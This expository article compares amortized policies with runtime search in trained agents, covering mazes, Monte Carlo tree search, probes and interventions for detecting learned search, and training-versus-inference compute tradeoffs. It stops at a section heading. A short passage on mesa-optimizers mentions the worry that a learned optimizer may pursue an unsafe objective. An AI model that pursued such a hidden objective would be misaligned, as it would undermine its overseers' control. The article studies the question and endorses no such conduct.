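# When training produces policies that answer from memory and when it produces search

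## Two ways to choose an action: a stored answer and a search

An artificial agent, such as a chess program, a robot controller or a language model working on a task, can choose an action in two basic ways. An amortized policy is a learned mapping from situations to actions. Training finds good actions in advance, so each later decision takes a small, fixed amount of computation. In runtime search, the agent generates several candidate actions or plans when a decision is due, evaluates them and picks one. Engineers have deliberately built both kinds of agent for decades. It is harder to say which method a neural network has acquired when neither was built in, and which training conditions lead to each.

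### One maze, solved twice

A maze is laid out on a four-by-four grid, with walls between some of the squares. The exit is in one corner and the entrance is in the opposite corner, six moves away. No square is farther from the exit. A walker can try to move up, down, left or right, and stays in place if it hits a wall.

One solution is a table that lists a move for every square. To fill it, we write 0 on the exit, leave the other fifteen squares blank, and sweep over those fifteen repeatedly, each time using the numbers from the previous sweep. At each square, we try all four moves on paper, find the neighbour with the lowest number, and write down that number plus one and the move that leads there. Each sweep takes 15 × 4 = 60 trial moves. The first sweep fills in the squares next to the exit, the second fills in those two moves away, and so on, so six sweeps (360 trial moves) complete the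 table. After that, each decision takes one look-up.

The other solution is to search without preparing anything in advance. At the entrance, the walker imagines every sequence of one move, then every sequence of two, and continues until some sequence reaches the exit. That takes 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 + 4,096 = 5,460 trial moves to choose a single step. If the walker keeps a list of the squares reached and never explores from the same square twice, the search takes at most 60 trial moves. Six such searches take as much computation as building the whole table, so a walker who will pass through often should build the table.

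If someone moves the exit, the table is wrong and rebuilding it takes another 360 trial moves, while a search with the new map takes the same amount of work as before. A table also needs an entry for every situation, which is practical for sixteen squares but not for chess. In large problems, a neural network therefore replaces the table. It can give an answer for situations that never came up in training, though the answer may be wrong.

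### Policies, values and models

The sweeping procedure is a simple case of value iteration, a standard method from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves its behaviour from rewards. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, sets out the vocabulary. A policy π is any rule that picks an action from the agent's current state, a = π(s). Both solutions to the maze are policies in this broad sense, which is why the word "amortized" has to do some work. A value function gives the total reward the agent can expect from a state onwards if it follows a given policy:

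$$V_\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t \;\Big|\; s_0=s\Big]$$

Here r is the reward at each step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. Murphy illustrates the discount with a corridor of five squares whose only reward, worth 1, is at the bottom end. With γ = 1, both moves from the middle square have the value 1, because an agent that goes the wrong way can still turn round, so comparing the values doesn't show which move is better. With γ = 0.9, the move towards the reward is worth 0.9 and the move away is worth 0.729. An agent that has stored those two numbers can act well by comparing them, without considering what lies further down the corridor.

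A world model predicts the next state and the reward that an action will lead to. In the maze, the map is the world model. In model-free reinforcement learning, the agent has no world model. It tries actions in the real environment and adjusts its policy or its values according to the rewards, which can take a great many trials. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent first learns a world model, then uses it to compute a policy or to look ahead.

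An agent can learn from a model and still act from a stored answer, so the distinction between "model-based" and "model-free" is not the same as the one between search and stored answers. The maze table, for example, came from a map, but the walker who uses it doesn't need the map. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the standard terms for the two uses of a model: decision-time planning, in which the agent consults the model to choose its present action, and background planning, in which it consults the model during training to learn a better policy or value function. Dreamer, a family of agents that Murphy describes, uses background planning. Its policy trains on imaginary episodes that the world model generates. The third version learned to make diamonds in the video game Minecraft after 17 days of training without human demonstrations, and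 its policy maps its internal state directly to an action.

Neither background planning nor decision-time planning is always better. Alver and Precup (2022), in *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared the two in domains that require fast responses. Background planning did better when both methods were used in their classical forms. In their modern forms, decision-time planning did as well or better, both when the agent learned a task and when it transferred to a new one.

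When a neural network replaces the table, the look-up becomes a forward pass, which is one run of the network from input to output. A forward pass can take milliseconds on a graphics processor, and it uses the same number of layers for a hard position as for an easy one.

### Monte Carlo tree search

The search in the maze was exhaustive, which is infeasible for most interesting problems. A typical position has about 35 possible moves in chess and about 180 in Go, so the number of possible sequences becomes huge within a few turns. Monte Carlo tree search, which dates from 2006, uses limited computation to explore the sequences that look promising. It builds a tree whose nodes are positions and whose branches are moves. The algorithm repeats four steps, which *Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Świechowski, Godlewski and colleagues, 2021) describes as follows.

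1. Selection. Start from the current position and follow the tree downwards, choosing a move at each node by a rule that balances good results so far against lack of trials.
2. Expansion. On reaching the edge of the tree, add at least one new position to it.
3. Simulation. From there, play random moves until the game ends, and note the result.
4. Backpropagation. Carry the result back up the path and update the average score and visit count of every move on it. (The word has a different meaning in the training of neural networks.)

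The usual selection rule first tries every move once. After that it picks the move a with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a)+C\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)}}$$

where Q(s,a) is the average result of the move so far, N(s) counts the visits to the position, N(s,a) counts the trials of the move, and C is a constant, often √2 to begin with. Suppose a position has had 100 visits. Move A has an average of 0.6 over 80 trials and move B an average of 0.5 over 20. The formula gives A about 0.94 and B about 1.18, so the next simulation goes to B, the weaker move on present evidence, because the evidence about it is thin.

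The method needs only a world model, which here is the rules of the game. It took Go programs from the level of an average amateur (14 kyu) to that of an advanced player below professional strength (5 dan). In chess-like games, though, it can favour a move that looks strong across many random continuations but loses to one precise reply. An operator can stop the search after any number of rounds and get the best move found so far, which computer scientists call the anytime property. More rounds make that move more likely to be the best one.

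### Where the word "amortized" comes from

To amortize a cost is to spread it over time, as a firm spreads the price of a machine over the years of its use. The word entered this field through Bayesian inference, the problem of working back from an observation to its probable hidden causes. In *Learning Stochastic Inverses*, Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman (2013) noted that exact inference takes a lot of computation and even approximate algorithms take many iterations, yet humans recognize a word or a face within a few hundred milliseconds. They suggested that people and robots face many similar inference problems and can compute in advance to answer later ones quickly, rather than solving each from scratch.

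Gershman and Goodman (2014), in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, then looked for such reuse in people. They showed 146 participants a hierarchy of military officers whom an enemy was trying to bribe, and asked how likely particular officers were to defect. One question was a component of a harder one. When the easier question came first, participants' answers to it predicted their answers to the harder one (a correlation of 0.28), but there was no significant relation when it came second. In a second experiment, participants also answered the harder question faster if they had already seen its component. The correlation is modest, but it fits the idea that people store the results of inferences and build on them.

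Machine learning took up the idea in variational inference. The exact answer to an inference problem is a probability distribution p(z|x) over hidden causes z given an observation x, and it is usually too expensive to compute. Variational inference replaces it with the closest member of a family of simple distributions q, where a parameter λ picks out the member and the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures the distance. There are two ways to find λ:

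$$\begin{aligned}
\text{an answer for each input:}\quad & \lambda^*(x)=\arg\min_{\lambda}\ \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z;\lambda)\,\|\,p(z\mid x)\big)\\[4pt]
\text{one function for all inputs:}\quad & \phi^*=\arg\min_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z;f_\phi(x))\,\|\,p(z\mid x)\big)\Big]
\end{aligned}$$

The first line describes a new optimization for every x. In the second, the weights φ of a function f are optimized once, on average over many inputs, and each new x then requires only one evaluation of f. This can be much faster. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) reports a case in which a trained network solved a batch of 1,024 such problems in 0.4 milliseconds, while solving them from scratch to the same quality took 8 seconds.

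The amortization gap is the quality lost by using one shared function instead of optimizing separately for each input. Margossian and Blei (2023), in *Amortized Variational Inference*, prove that the shared function can at best match the separate optimizations. The core of the proof is that the function must give identical inputs the same answer, while separate optimizations may give them different ones. Some models lose no quality under this restriction, but for others, such as hidden Markov models, where each hidden state depends on its neighbours in a sequence, they show that the gap remains even if the function is given more of the data.

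Amos extends the scheme beyond statistics. The divergence can be replaced with any objective. If x is the state of a robot and the answer is the forces at its joints, the second line of the display is a learned control policy. He also distinguishes fully amortized models from semi-amortized ones. Once trained, a fully amortized model relies on that training for the quality of its answer and never evaluates the objective to check it. A semi-amortized model evaluates the objective and typically improves its answer over several rounds.

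### Direct and amortized optimization in AI agents

Beren Millidge (2022), in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, applied the distinction to debates about AI agents because he expected the two kinds to differ in safety. Direct optimization computes a response to the present situation, and his standard example is Monte Carlo tree search. Amortized optimization fits a function to data about good solutions and then applies that function to new cases. With unlimited computation, a direct optimizer finds the best solution to the problem, while an amortized one makes the best prediction of the solution that its training data allow. If those data contain only mediocre chess, the move it predicts will differ from the best move that a direct optimizer would find.

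Millidge's account is a little imprecise about reinforcement learning. He calls the split "closely related" to the one between model-free and model-based methods, but Dreamer shows how much the two splits can differ. A reinforcement learner also usually has no collection of correct solutions to fit, so it must estimate from rewards which actions were good. Millidge acknowledges this second difficulty, and it does not undermine the main distinction, which concerns when the work of finding a good action is done.

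Most strong systems that search also rely on stored answers. AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, runs a tree search with a neural network inside it. For each new position the network proposes likely moves, which keeps the tree narrow, and estimates who will win, so the search doesn't have to play every line to the end. The network also trains on the search results. Opening books are an older mixture, in which programmers can run a tree search for days on the first moves of a game and save the results for later programs to play from memory. In statistics, *Brain-like Variational Inference* (2024) describes methods that combine the speed of an amortized guess with the accuracy of iterative refinement. Because one system can use both approaches, it is often useful to ask how much of the work happens in advance and how much happens when the system chooses an action.

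### Who or what settles whether a system searches

Arguments about whether AI systems "will use search" often run together three quite different routes by which a system could come to do so.

The most familiar way to get a system that searches is for a designer to attach a search program, as the makers of AlphaZero did. The designer can see how much each extra second of search improves play and set the search time accordingly. In one competition for programs that play simple video games, entries based on simulation dominate even though the limit is 40 milliseconds per move.

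A second route is gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights in small steps to reduce its error. The amount of compute per decision is usually fixed before training begins. A twelve-layer network applies twelve layers to every input, and adjusting the weights can't add another. Gradient descent can change what those layers compute. They might store more rules or carry out a few steps of look-ahead, and training favors whichever reduces the error more with the same compute. A designer can build a deeper network, or run a recurrent one (a network that feeds its own state back into itself) for extra steps, but then the designer, rather than gradient descent, has chosen to use more compute per decision.

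Reinforcement learning is different again when the agent controls how long it thinks, because thinking longer is then an action that rewards can strengthen or weaken. The main current example is language models that write out reasoning before they answer. Suppose that a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and that further reasoning raises the chance of one from 0.6 to 0.7. Training favours the longer reasoning if the penalty for the extra time is 0.05, but the shorter if the penalty is 0.2.

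Only the designer and an agent that controls its own thinking time can directly use more time to get better actions; gradient descent can't do this when the amount of computation is fixed. So the fact that search makes programs much stronger doesn't by itself show that training will produce networks that search, though this is a common inference. The evidence that search helps so much comes largely from programs whose designers could add thousands of simulations per move. A network with a fixed number of layers can't add computation this way, and any search it learns has to be more useful than stored rules that use the same layers.

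## What counts as search inside a trained network

If a chess program has a hand-written tree search, anyone who reads the code can see where it generates moves and where it scores them. A trained network has only weights and activations (the numbers its layers compute for a given input), so researchers must define search before they can look for it there. Their definitions differ enough that two teams can study the same kind of network, agree on most of the facts, and still disagree about whether it searches.

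### Competing definitions

Much of the debate goes back to *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019). They call a system an optimizer if it searches a space of possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". A trained model that does this is a mesa-optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle but isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching and the cap does none. The definition depends on internal structure, so two systems can behave identically even though only one is an optimizer.

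Hubinger and colleagues care about objectives because they worry about systems that push consistently towards an unsafe one. They assume that search gives a system enough structure to have a coherent objective, though they concede in a footnote that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for having one.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, leave out the explicit objective and require a comparison. Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back. A plan, in their terms, is a sequence of future actions. Search is a process that generates several plans, evaluates their predicted outcomes and selects the one with the highest value. The plans may be partial and the evaluation may be rough. They also define what it takes for a network to represent a plan at all. A simple model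 m must be able to read the later actions from the network's present internal state:

$$a_k \approx m(z_t, s_k)\quad\text{for } k>t$$

Here z is the internal state at the current time t, and a is the action the agent will take if it reaches situation s at a later time k. Changing z must also change the agent's later actions in the way m predicts.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* introduces a looser test for agents without an explicit world model. An agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence. This is close to how classical AI and neuroscience use the term, and it doesn't require two plans to exist at once. An agent that drafts one route, detects that a wall blocks it, and repairs it would pass this test but could fail the one that requires a choice between competing plans.

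Whether a network counts as searching can depend on the definition. Researchers using the looser test concluded that a Sokoban agent plans. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) concluded, with low confidence, that an agent of the same design doesn't search, because they couldn't find any value by which it ranked its plans. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues analyzed that same trained network in more detail in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) and called it a mesa-optimizer.

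### Look-ahead, heuristics and refinement

Look-ahead means using information about specific future moves to choose the present one. A chess player looks ahead when they see that a knight sacrifice forces a pawn to capture, after which a rook gives checkmate. To search, the player would also have to examine another move and prefer the sacrifice because it turns out better. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) make the same distinction in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. They tested for look-ahead along a single line of play and left open whether the network compares several.

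A heuristic links features of a situation to an action without working out what the action leads to. Jenner and colleagues give the example of the knight fork, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once. Training favors forks because they win material, but a network can learn to play them by recognizing the pattern on the board, without representing the capture that follows. One such rule is weak, but a network can hold a great many, and there is some evidence that networks of this type tend to add up the results of many shallow computations. A large set of heuristics is therefore a serious alternative to search as an explanation whenever a network plays well.

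Iterative refinement, in which a network starts with a rough plan and improves it over several rounds, is harder to classify. If the network tries a small change each round, scores both versions and keeps the better one, it is searching. But a fixed rule, such as straightening any kink in a route, can improve the plan just as steadily without the network ever comparing two versions. The two processes are hard to tell apart from the sequence of plans alone.

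A search may be over constraints rather than plans or moves. *Searching for Search* (NicholasKees and janus, 2022) points out that people often search this way. A chess player looks for threats that any good plan must deal with, and someone planning a long trip knows it will involve a flight before settling the details. A network that worked like this would be searching, but a researcher who looked inside it for a list of candidate moves wouldn't find one.

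Learned search is runtime search that a network acquires through training and carries out with its own computation. The network must have several candidates, evaluate them in some way, and make a choice that depends on the evaluation. An explicit objective matters a good deal for questions about risk. The comparison of candidates is the important part for determining when the network does the work of finding a good action, because comparing them uses computation at decision time.

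### Selection and control

A thermostat has an objective, because it explicitly represents its target temperature, but it never compares options. It turns on the heating when the room is too cold. Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control*, a reply to the work on mesa-optimizers, uses cases like this to distinguish two things that people call optimization.

A selection process can produce and test many candidates, and only its final output matters, whereas a control process gets one run. A heat-seeking missile, for example, follows a single path through the air, and each correction affects where it can still go. We can judge a selection process by comparing its output with the other options available to it, but to judge a control process we have to imagine paths it never took.

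Selection and control often occur together. A chess program is a controller, since it plays one game in which every move counts, but it chooses each move by selection. An amortized policy is also a controller, and its selection happened during training. A guided missile may track its target with a simple world model and still compute its course from a formula. So neither an objective nor a world model is enough for search.

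Demski doesn't offer a sharp criterion, and the obvious ones fail. For example, selection usually comes with accurate feedback on each candidate, but a tree search in chess can only estimate how good a move is. The distinction is still useful because the 2019 definition covers only selection. It leaves out systems that achieve complicated ends without comparing options, and some of these, such as plants, are much more capable than a bottle cap.

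### Hard cases

The table applies the three definitions to the thermostat and to three less obvious cases.

| Case | Search for an explicit objective (Hubinger and colleagues) | Choice among several plans (Taufeeque and colleagues, 2024) | Plans formed, evaluated and acted on (*Interpreting Emergent Planning*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | No | No |
| Lookup table copied from a perfect search | No | No | No |
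| Network that spreads path signals across a grid | Disputed | Disputed | Yes |
| Program that keeps the best of ten answers | Yes, if the scorer is part of the system | Yes, if the answers are plans | Only if the scorer predicts consequences |

A table storing the best move for every chess position, as found by a perfect search, would play exactly as that search does. No definition counts the table as searching, because it only looks moves up. Any search program could have such a table, so good play alone doesn't reveal how moves are chosen. Such a table is impractical for chess, so strong play in new positions does rule out pure memorization, but it doesn't rule out heuristics that generalize beyond the training data.

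The grid case describes a real network, the Sokoban player that Taufeeque and colleagues examined in 2025. Signals start at the boxes and the targets and spread square by square, each marking a direction in which to push a box. Obstacles produce negative signals, which travel back along a path and erase it. Where two directions compete on one square, the stronger signal suppresses the weaker. This could be called search because rival paths exist at the same time and signal strength decides between them. The argument against is that the signals don't measure the length of a route, even though the agent loses some reward with every step. The network tends to choose shorter routes simply because their signals connect first.

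The case for search seems stronger because the process resembles the sweeps that filled the maze table, except that the network runs the process anew for each level. The network's evaluation is rough, but it still counts as evaluation. It is much less clear whether the signals amount to an "explicitly represented" objective, so the label "mesa-optimizer" is more doubtful than "search".

In the last case, a program draws ten answers from a language model, scores them and returns the best. Demski treats this kind of filter as the most basic form of selection, limited because it has only one round. NicholasKees and janus suggest measuring optimization in bits, with N bits for picking one solution from 2ᴺ candidates. Keeping the best of ten gives about 3.3 bits, while finding the only successful route among the 4,096 possible six-move sequences in a maze would take 12. The program searches at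 runtime, but this isn't learned search, because a programmer wrote the loop that compares the answers. The language model may or may not search while producing each answer.

### Extra compute and larger problems

Two behavioural tests provide evidence about whether a network searches, but neither is enough to show that it does. In the first, researchers give the network more computation before it acts and see whether it does better. For a recurrent game-playing agent, they add thinking steps, during which the agent repeatedly receives the same observation and its chosen actions have no effect. An improvement shows that the network can use the extra computation. In the second, researchers test the network on problems larger than any it trained on. Success suggests that it has learned a procedure it can repeat, rather than answers to particular cases.

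*On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues, 2024) studied DT-Net, a recurrent network trained to solve 9×9 mazes. With 3,000 iterations, DT-Net solved every test maze up to 99×99, so it passes both tests. But its outputs match those of dead-end filling, a method that never compares two routes, in 98.8% of about 143,000 test mazes. Dead-end filling blocks off any square with only one open neighbour, apart from the start and the target, and repeats this until only the route is left. Larger mazes have longer dead ends, so they need more rounds of filling.

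DT-Net fails on mazes with loops much as dead-end filling does, by leaving the loops in its answer, and running it for more than 30 iterations doesn't help. The start was a dead end in all its training mazes. When Knutson and colleagues let the start have several open neighbours, accuracy on 9×9 mazes fell from 100% to 72%, although dead-end filling would have solved them. A network can therefore solve mazes over a hundred times larger in area than its training mazes and still fail on some mazes after a small change unrelated to size.

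Failing these tests doesn't rule out search either. A network with a fixed number of layers can't use extra time, even if it searches within those layers. Another network may have a sound method whose signals fade over long distances. Taufeeque and colleagues got their agent, which trained on 10×10 boards, to solve a 40×40 level by multiplying by 1.4 the weights that extend its paths.

### Probes

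A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a given fact, such as a future move, from a network's activations. If it succeeds, the activations contain information that predicts the fact. But whenever an agent behaves predictably, its present situation carries information about its future actions, whether or not it has planned them. For example, the walker who follows the finished maze table takes the same route every time, so a probe that reads only the walker's present square can learn to predict the move five steps later, even though the walker stores no route.

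Researchers can check how much a probe computes on its own by training the same probe on the raw input, or on a copy of the network with random weights. In the chess study by Jenner and colleagues, a probe on the trained network found the destination of a coming move in 92% of puzzles, compared with 15% for the random copy. Training therefore very likely put this information in the network, but the network may still not use it.

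Networks sometimes contain information that they barely use or don't use at all. In the 2024 study by Taufeeque and colleagues, a probe for the agent's own future movements scored 72 out of 100 on F1, a measure that penalizes both misses and false alarms. When they altered the activations to change what the probe read, the agent's behaviour changed to match in only 7% of cases, or 21% by a more generous count. They later found that such probes had given weight to parts of the network that merely correlated with the plan. NicholasKees and janus describe the same danger in chess, where a probe for "king safety" might instead be detecting the number of pieces on the board.

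A failed probe shows only that the information isn't there in the form the researchers looked for. *Interpreting Emergent Planning* tested whether a Sokoban agent stores its plan as a list: the action in one step, the action in two steps, and so on. Probes for that list did only slightly better than probes on the raw board. The agent represented its plan square by square, as the direction in which it would next enter each square or push a box off it. Researchers who had probed only for the list might have concluded that the agent had no plan.

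### Interventions

To find out whether a network uses some information, researchers change its activations and see whether its behaviour changes as predicted. In activation patching, they run the network on two slightly different inputs and copy selected activations from one run into the other. In ablation, they set selected activations or connections to zero. They can also push the activations in a direction that a probe has found. If h is the list of activations and p the direction, the smallest change that raises the probe's reading to a level α is

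$$h' = h+\frac{p}{\lVert p\rVert^2}\,\max\big(0,\ \alpha-h\cdot p\big)$$

If the agent then takes the action that the new reading predicts, the information plays a part in its decision.

Interventions can also mislead. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, notes that patching can miss effects spread over many components. In that paper, probes found the opponent's replies in the network, but patching gave no conclusive sign that they mattered. A forceful edit may also just damage the network. NicholasKees and janus ask whether anyone could make an addition network treat 2 + 2 as 5 without ruining its arithmetic.

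Most interventions also test for a plan or for look-ahead, but neither is search by itself. To show search, researchers have to interfere with the network's comparison of alternatives. Cruz disturbed the squares that mattered to one line of play and found that the chess network often switched to an alternative line, which suggests that it had processed both. In a Sokoban level with two equally good routes, Taufeeque and colleagues cut the connections through which the two directions suppress each other, and both routes stayed active. This is stronger evidence because it identifies the part of the network that selects a route.

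Identifying a mechanism inside a network may not be enough to establish what the network does. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) concerns chess puzzles in which learned habits override look-ahead. Jenner and colleagues' results don't show how often their network relies on look-ahead in ordinary positions, because they kept only puzzles that the network solved and a weaker one didn't, where look-ahead was more likely.

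## Trading training compute against compute at decision time

A developer trains an agent once, but the agent may search at every decision. More training compute (the arithmetic that produces the weights) or more runtime compute (the arithmetic behind each later decision) usually makes an agent stronger, so a developer can often reach a given level of strength by using more of one and less of the other. Which mix uses the least total compute depends on how much of one replaces how much of the other, and on how many decisions the agent will make.

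### The exchange rate in Hex

In Hex, two players take turns placing tokens on a rhombic board, and each tries to connect their own two sides. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, chose the game because it is easy to make harder by enlarging the board. He trained about 200 AlphaZero models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, varying network size and training length. He then had the models play each other and converted the results into Elo ratings. On the Elo scale, a player with a 400-point lead has an expected score of about 91%.

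Between random play and perfect play, each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 Elo. All the agents used a search tree of 64 nodes per move, in training and in these matches. For the 9×9 board, Jones also tested some of them with trees of 1 to 512 nodes. A lightly trained network with a large tree could match a heavily trained one with a small tree. With each tenfold increase in training compute, an agent could play equally well using about a fifteenth of the runtime compute.

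The trade ends when the search tree has only one node. The agent is then a purely amortized policy, meaning the network chooses a move without examining any continuation. If the network stays the same size, ten times the training compute cuts a 64-node search to about four nodes, and about 34 times the training compute cuts it to one.

Jones had expected runtime compute to be much "cheaper" than training compute, and was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. His explanation is that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve the network across the whole distribution of positions. The absolute amounts differ greatly. By a rough count, a network with eight layers of 512 neurons takes 4 million operations to evaluate a position, so a 64-node search takes about 260 million. Jones's largest training runs took 10¹⁷, nearly 400 million times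 as many. The "ten for fifteen" rate therefore compares multiples of compute, and the extra training takes far more operations than it saves on any single decision.

### Later measurements in games

Later studies measure parts of this trade in other games. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, trained AlphaZero agents on Connect Four and Pentago, a game of five in a row on a board with rotating quarters. Ten times the training compute added about 220 Elo in both games, less than half as much as in Hex. They don't know why the gain was smaller, but suggest the cause may be the games themselves or the shape of the networks. They don't give an exchange rate between training compute and compute at decision time.

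*Efficient Thinking* (Alsakka, 2026), a white paper by an individual programmer, provides enough data to estimate a rough rate for chess. With a small fixed network, each doubling of search between 800 and 12,800 simulations per move added about 55 Elo. Eight times more training data added about 90 Elo, the same gain as roughly tripling the search. At Jones's rate, eight times the training compute would match more than eleven times the search. The comparison is loose, since data and compute aren't the same thing and the ratings have error margins of 76 points or more.

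Margins like these matter because an exchange rate is only meaningful if the two agents are equally strong. Alsakka found a new way of arranging the search that at first seemed to give the same strength 4.8 times faster, but in a direct match over thousands of games it was about 200 Elo weaker with the same number of simulations and no stronger when given the same time.

The rate also changes as search increases. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), a network rated 1,658 without search reached 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move, but the last tenfold increase added only 137 points. The same project used distillation to train a much smaller network to reproduce the large one's output. Even with ten times more search, the small network was weaker, scoring 2,873 with 100,000 searches per move compared with the large network's 3,114 with 10,000.

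### Language models

Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* gives estimates of this tradeoff for several techniques, taken from a 2023 review by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson. With tree search in games, training and runtime compute trade about evenly, up to a factor of 40 (1.6 orders of magnitude) each. Drawing many answers from a language model can make up for 1,000 times less training compute if the answers are easy to check, but it takes up to a million times the runtime compute. When answers are hard to check, the method can make up for only 10 times less training compute, using about 28 times the runtime compute. Villalobos and Atkinson's rule of thumb is that cutting either kind of compute tenfold requires somewhat more than a tenfold increase in the other.

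A more recent estimate is very close to Jones's. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, compared public results on GPQA-diamond, a set of difficult science questions. To score 70%, models trained with about 10²⁴ operations needed 1.6 million tokens of output, and models trained with about 10²⁵ needed 111,300. The ratio is about 14, although he gives it as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be 25. The agreement with Hex is probably partly luck. Most developers of closed models don't disclose their training compute, so he used estimates. Tokens are also an imperfect measure of runtime compute, because a larger model does more arithmetic for each one.

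*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) holds model size fixed by comparing successive training checkpoints of one 32-billion-parameter model. Later checkpoints needed less runtime compute to solve a given number of deliberately misleading mathematics problems.

Reinforcement learning seems to be a less efficient use of compute. Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, estimates from OpenAI's charts that ten times more reinforcement learning improves a reasoning model only as much as about three times more runtime compute. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that scaling runtime compute is often more efficient, but says it is hard to draw strong conclusions from a few points on charts with unlabelled axes. It also notes that one newer training algorithm has improved performance more than twice as fast with compute as an older one, so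 Ord's figure may describe early methods rather than reinforcement learning in general.

Training and runtime compute can substitute for each other in language models, but not at a constant rate. Increasing training compute tenfold has had the same effect as increasing runtime compute by a factor of anywhere from about 3, in Ord's estimate for reinforcement learning, to about 100 on average, when a model generates many answers and checking them takes little compute.

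Planning to use a lot of compute at runtime can also change which model a developer should train. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) estimates that training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND operations, and that drawing k answers takes about 2Nk operations per token. A smaller model needs less compute per answer, so the same budget allows more attempts. Across 106 small models and eight tasks, the best choice was a much smaller model trained on far more than the customary 20 tokens per parameter. The paper counts a problem as solved if any of the k answers is right, so its measure suits tasks where the right answer can be recognized.

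### The break-even sum

Suppose that training costs T, each decision costs s, and the agent will make n decisions. At Jones's rate, a developer can get the same strength by spending 10T on training and s/15 per decision. The extra training pays for itself when

$$10T+\frac{ns}{15}<T+ns \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad n>\frac{9}{1-\tfrac{1}{15}}\cdot\frac{T}{s}\approx 9.6\,\frac{T}{s}$$

If training costs $100,000 and a decision costs one cent, break-even comes after about 96 million decisions. A service that makes a million decisions a day reaches that point in just over three months. A laboratory that makes a thousand a day would need 264 years, so it should keep the cheaper training and search.

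For a Hex agent trained with 10¹⁶ operations and using a 64-node search, the answer is about 380 million moves, or more than nine million games even at 40 moves each.

The exact exchange rate hardly affects this result, because the extra 9T for training dominates the sum:

| Measurement | Runtime saving from 10 times the training compute | Decisions needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Hex (Jones) | 15 times | 9.6 T/s |
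| GPQA-diamond (Ruiloba Portilla) | about 14 times, in tokens | 9.7 T/s |
| Even trade (Epoch AI's simplification) | 10 times | 10 T/s |
| Reinforcement learning of language models (Ord) | about 3 times | 13.5 T/s |

In Ord's case, T covers only the reinforcement learning, so a developer who has spent little on that so far can multiply T by ten without adding much to the total cost.

A tenfold increase in training compute is often larger than it needs to be. At the break-even point in Hex, both options use about 10.6T over the agent's lifetime, while tripling the training compute would bring the total to only about 5.6T. Epoch AI proves a general rule for the best split. If β orders of magnitude of training compute trade for α orders of runtime compute, total compute is lowest when training takes a share α/(α+β) of it. Jones's rate gives training 54% and Ord's gives it about a third, so the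 best split is fairly balanced in both cases. Under this rule, an agent that will make more decisions should have more training and less search per decision.

A developer can also make the trade in reverse. *FLOP-Efficient Training* (2026) describes a method that stops training a language model early and makes up the difference in accuracy with extra compute at runtime. The method cut training compute by up to 92% without loss of accuracy. The paper also gives a formal bound on when this saves compute overall. The approach is attractive for a model that will answer few questions before its developer replaces it.

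### Repetition, stakes and deadlines

The sum treats all decisions alike, but training helps most with situations that come up often. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, sorted Connect Four positions by how often they came up in play. The networks' estimates of who would win were most accurate for the most common positions and grew worse as positions became rarer. The rare positions were easy for a conventional search program because they tend to come late in the game, when few moves remain, so the networks' stored answers were least accurate where search needed the least compute.

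Training can favor positions that occur often but don't matter much. In checkers and the African board game Oware, many late positions recur across games. Neumann and Gros found that the largest networks improved on these at the expense of more important early positions, and played worse overall than smaller networks.

Some repetition occurs only within one user's requests or in questions about one document. If a long report is likely to draw many questions, a language model can work through it beforehand and save its conclusions. *Sleep-time Compute* (2025) found that this preparation let models reach similar accuracy with much less computation when answering. The method falls between training and search because the saved conclusions can be reused for every question about the report, but the weights stay unchanged.

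The break-even calculation holds the quality of decisions constant, so it doesn't account for stakes. When a better decision matters a lot, it can make sense to use more compute both in training and at decision time. In the self-play chess project, the last tenfold increase in search added 137 Elo, which gives an expected score of about 69% against the same program with a tenth of the search. That gain would justify the extra search in a championship match, but perhaps not in a casual game.

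A deadline can limit search even when search would use less total compute than further training. On Alsakka's computer, choosing a move with the network alone took about 2 milliseconds, while 800 simulations took 1.3 seconds and 12,800 took 14 seconds. Running simulations in batches makes this several times faster, but a controller that must respond within 5 milliseconds would still have little time to search. Its designer can improve it only through training or faster hardware.

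A bigger network doesn't always help when decision time is limited, because it takes longer to run. Neumann and Gros gave Connect Four agents of different sizes the same compute per move, so larger networks had fewer search steps. Strength rose with size at first, but the largest networks fell below the trend, and this falloff began at smaller sizes when the compute budget was small.

### When to search: uncertainty and the cost of time

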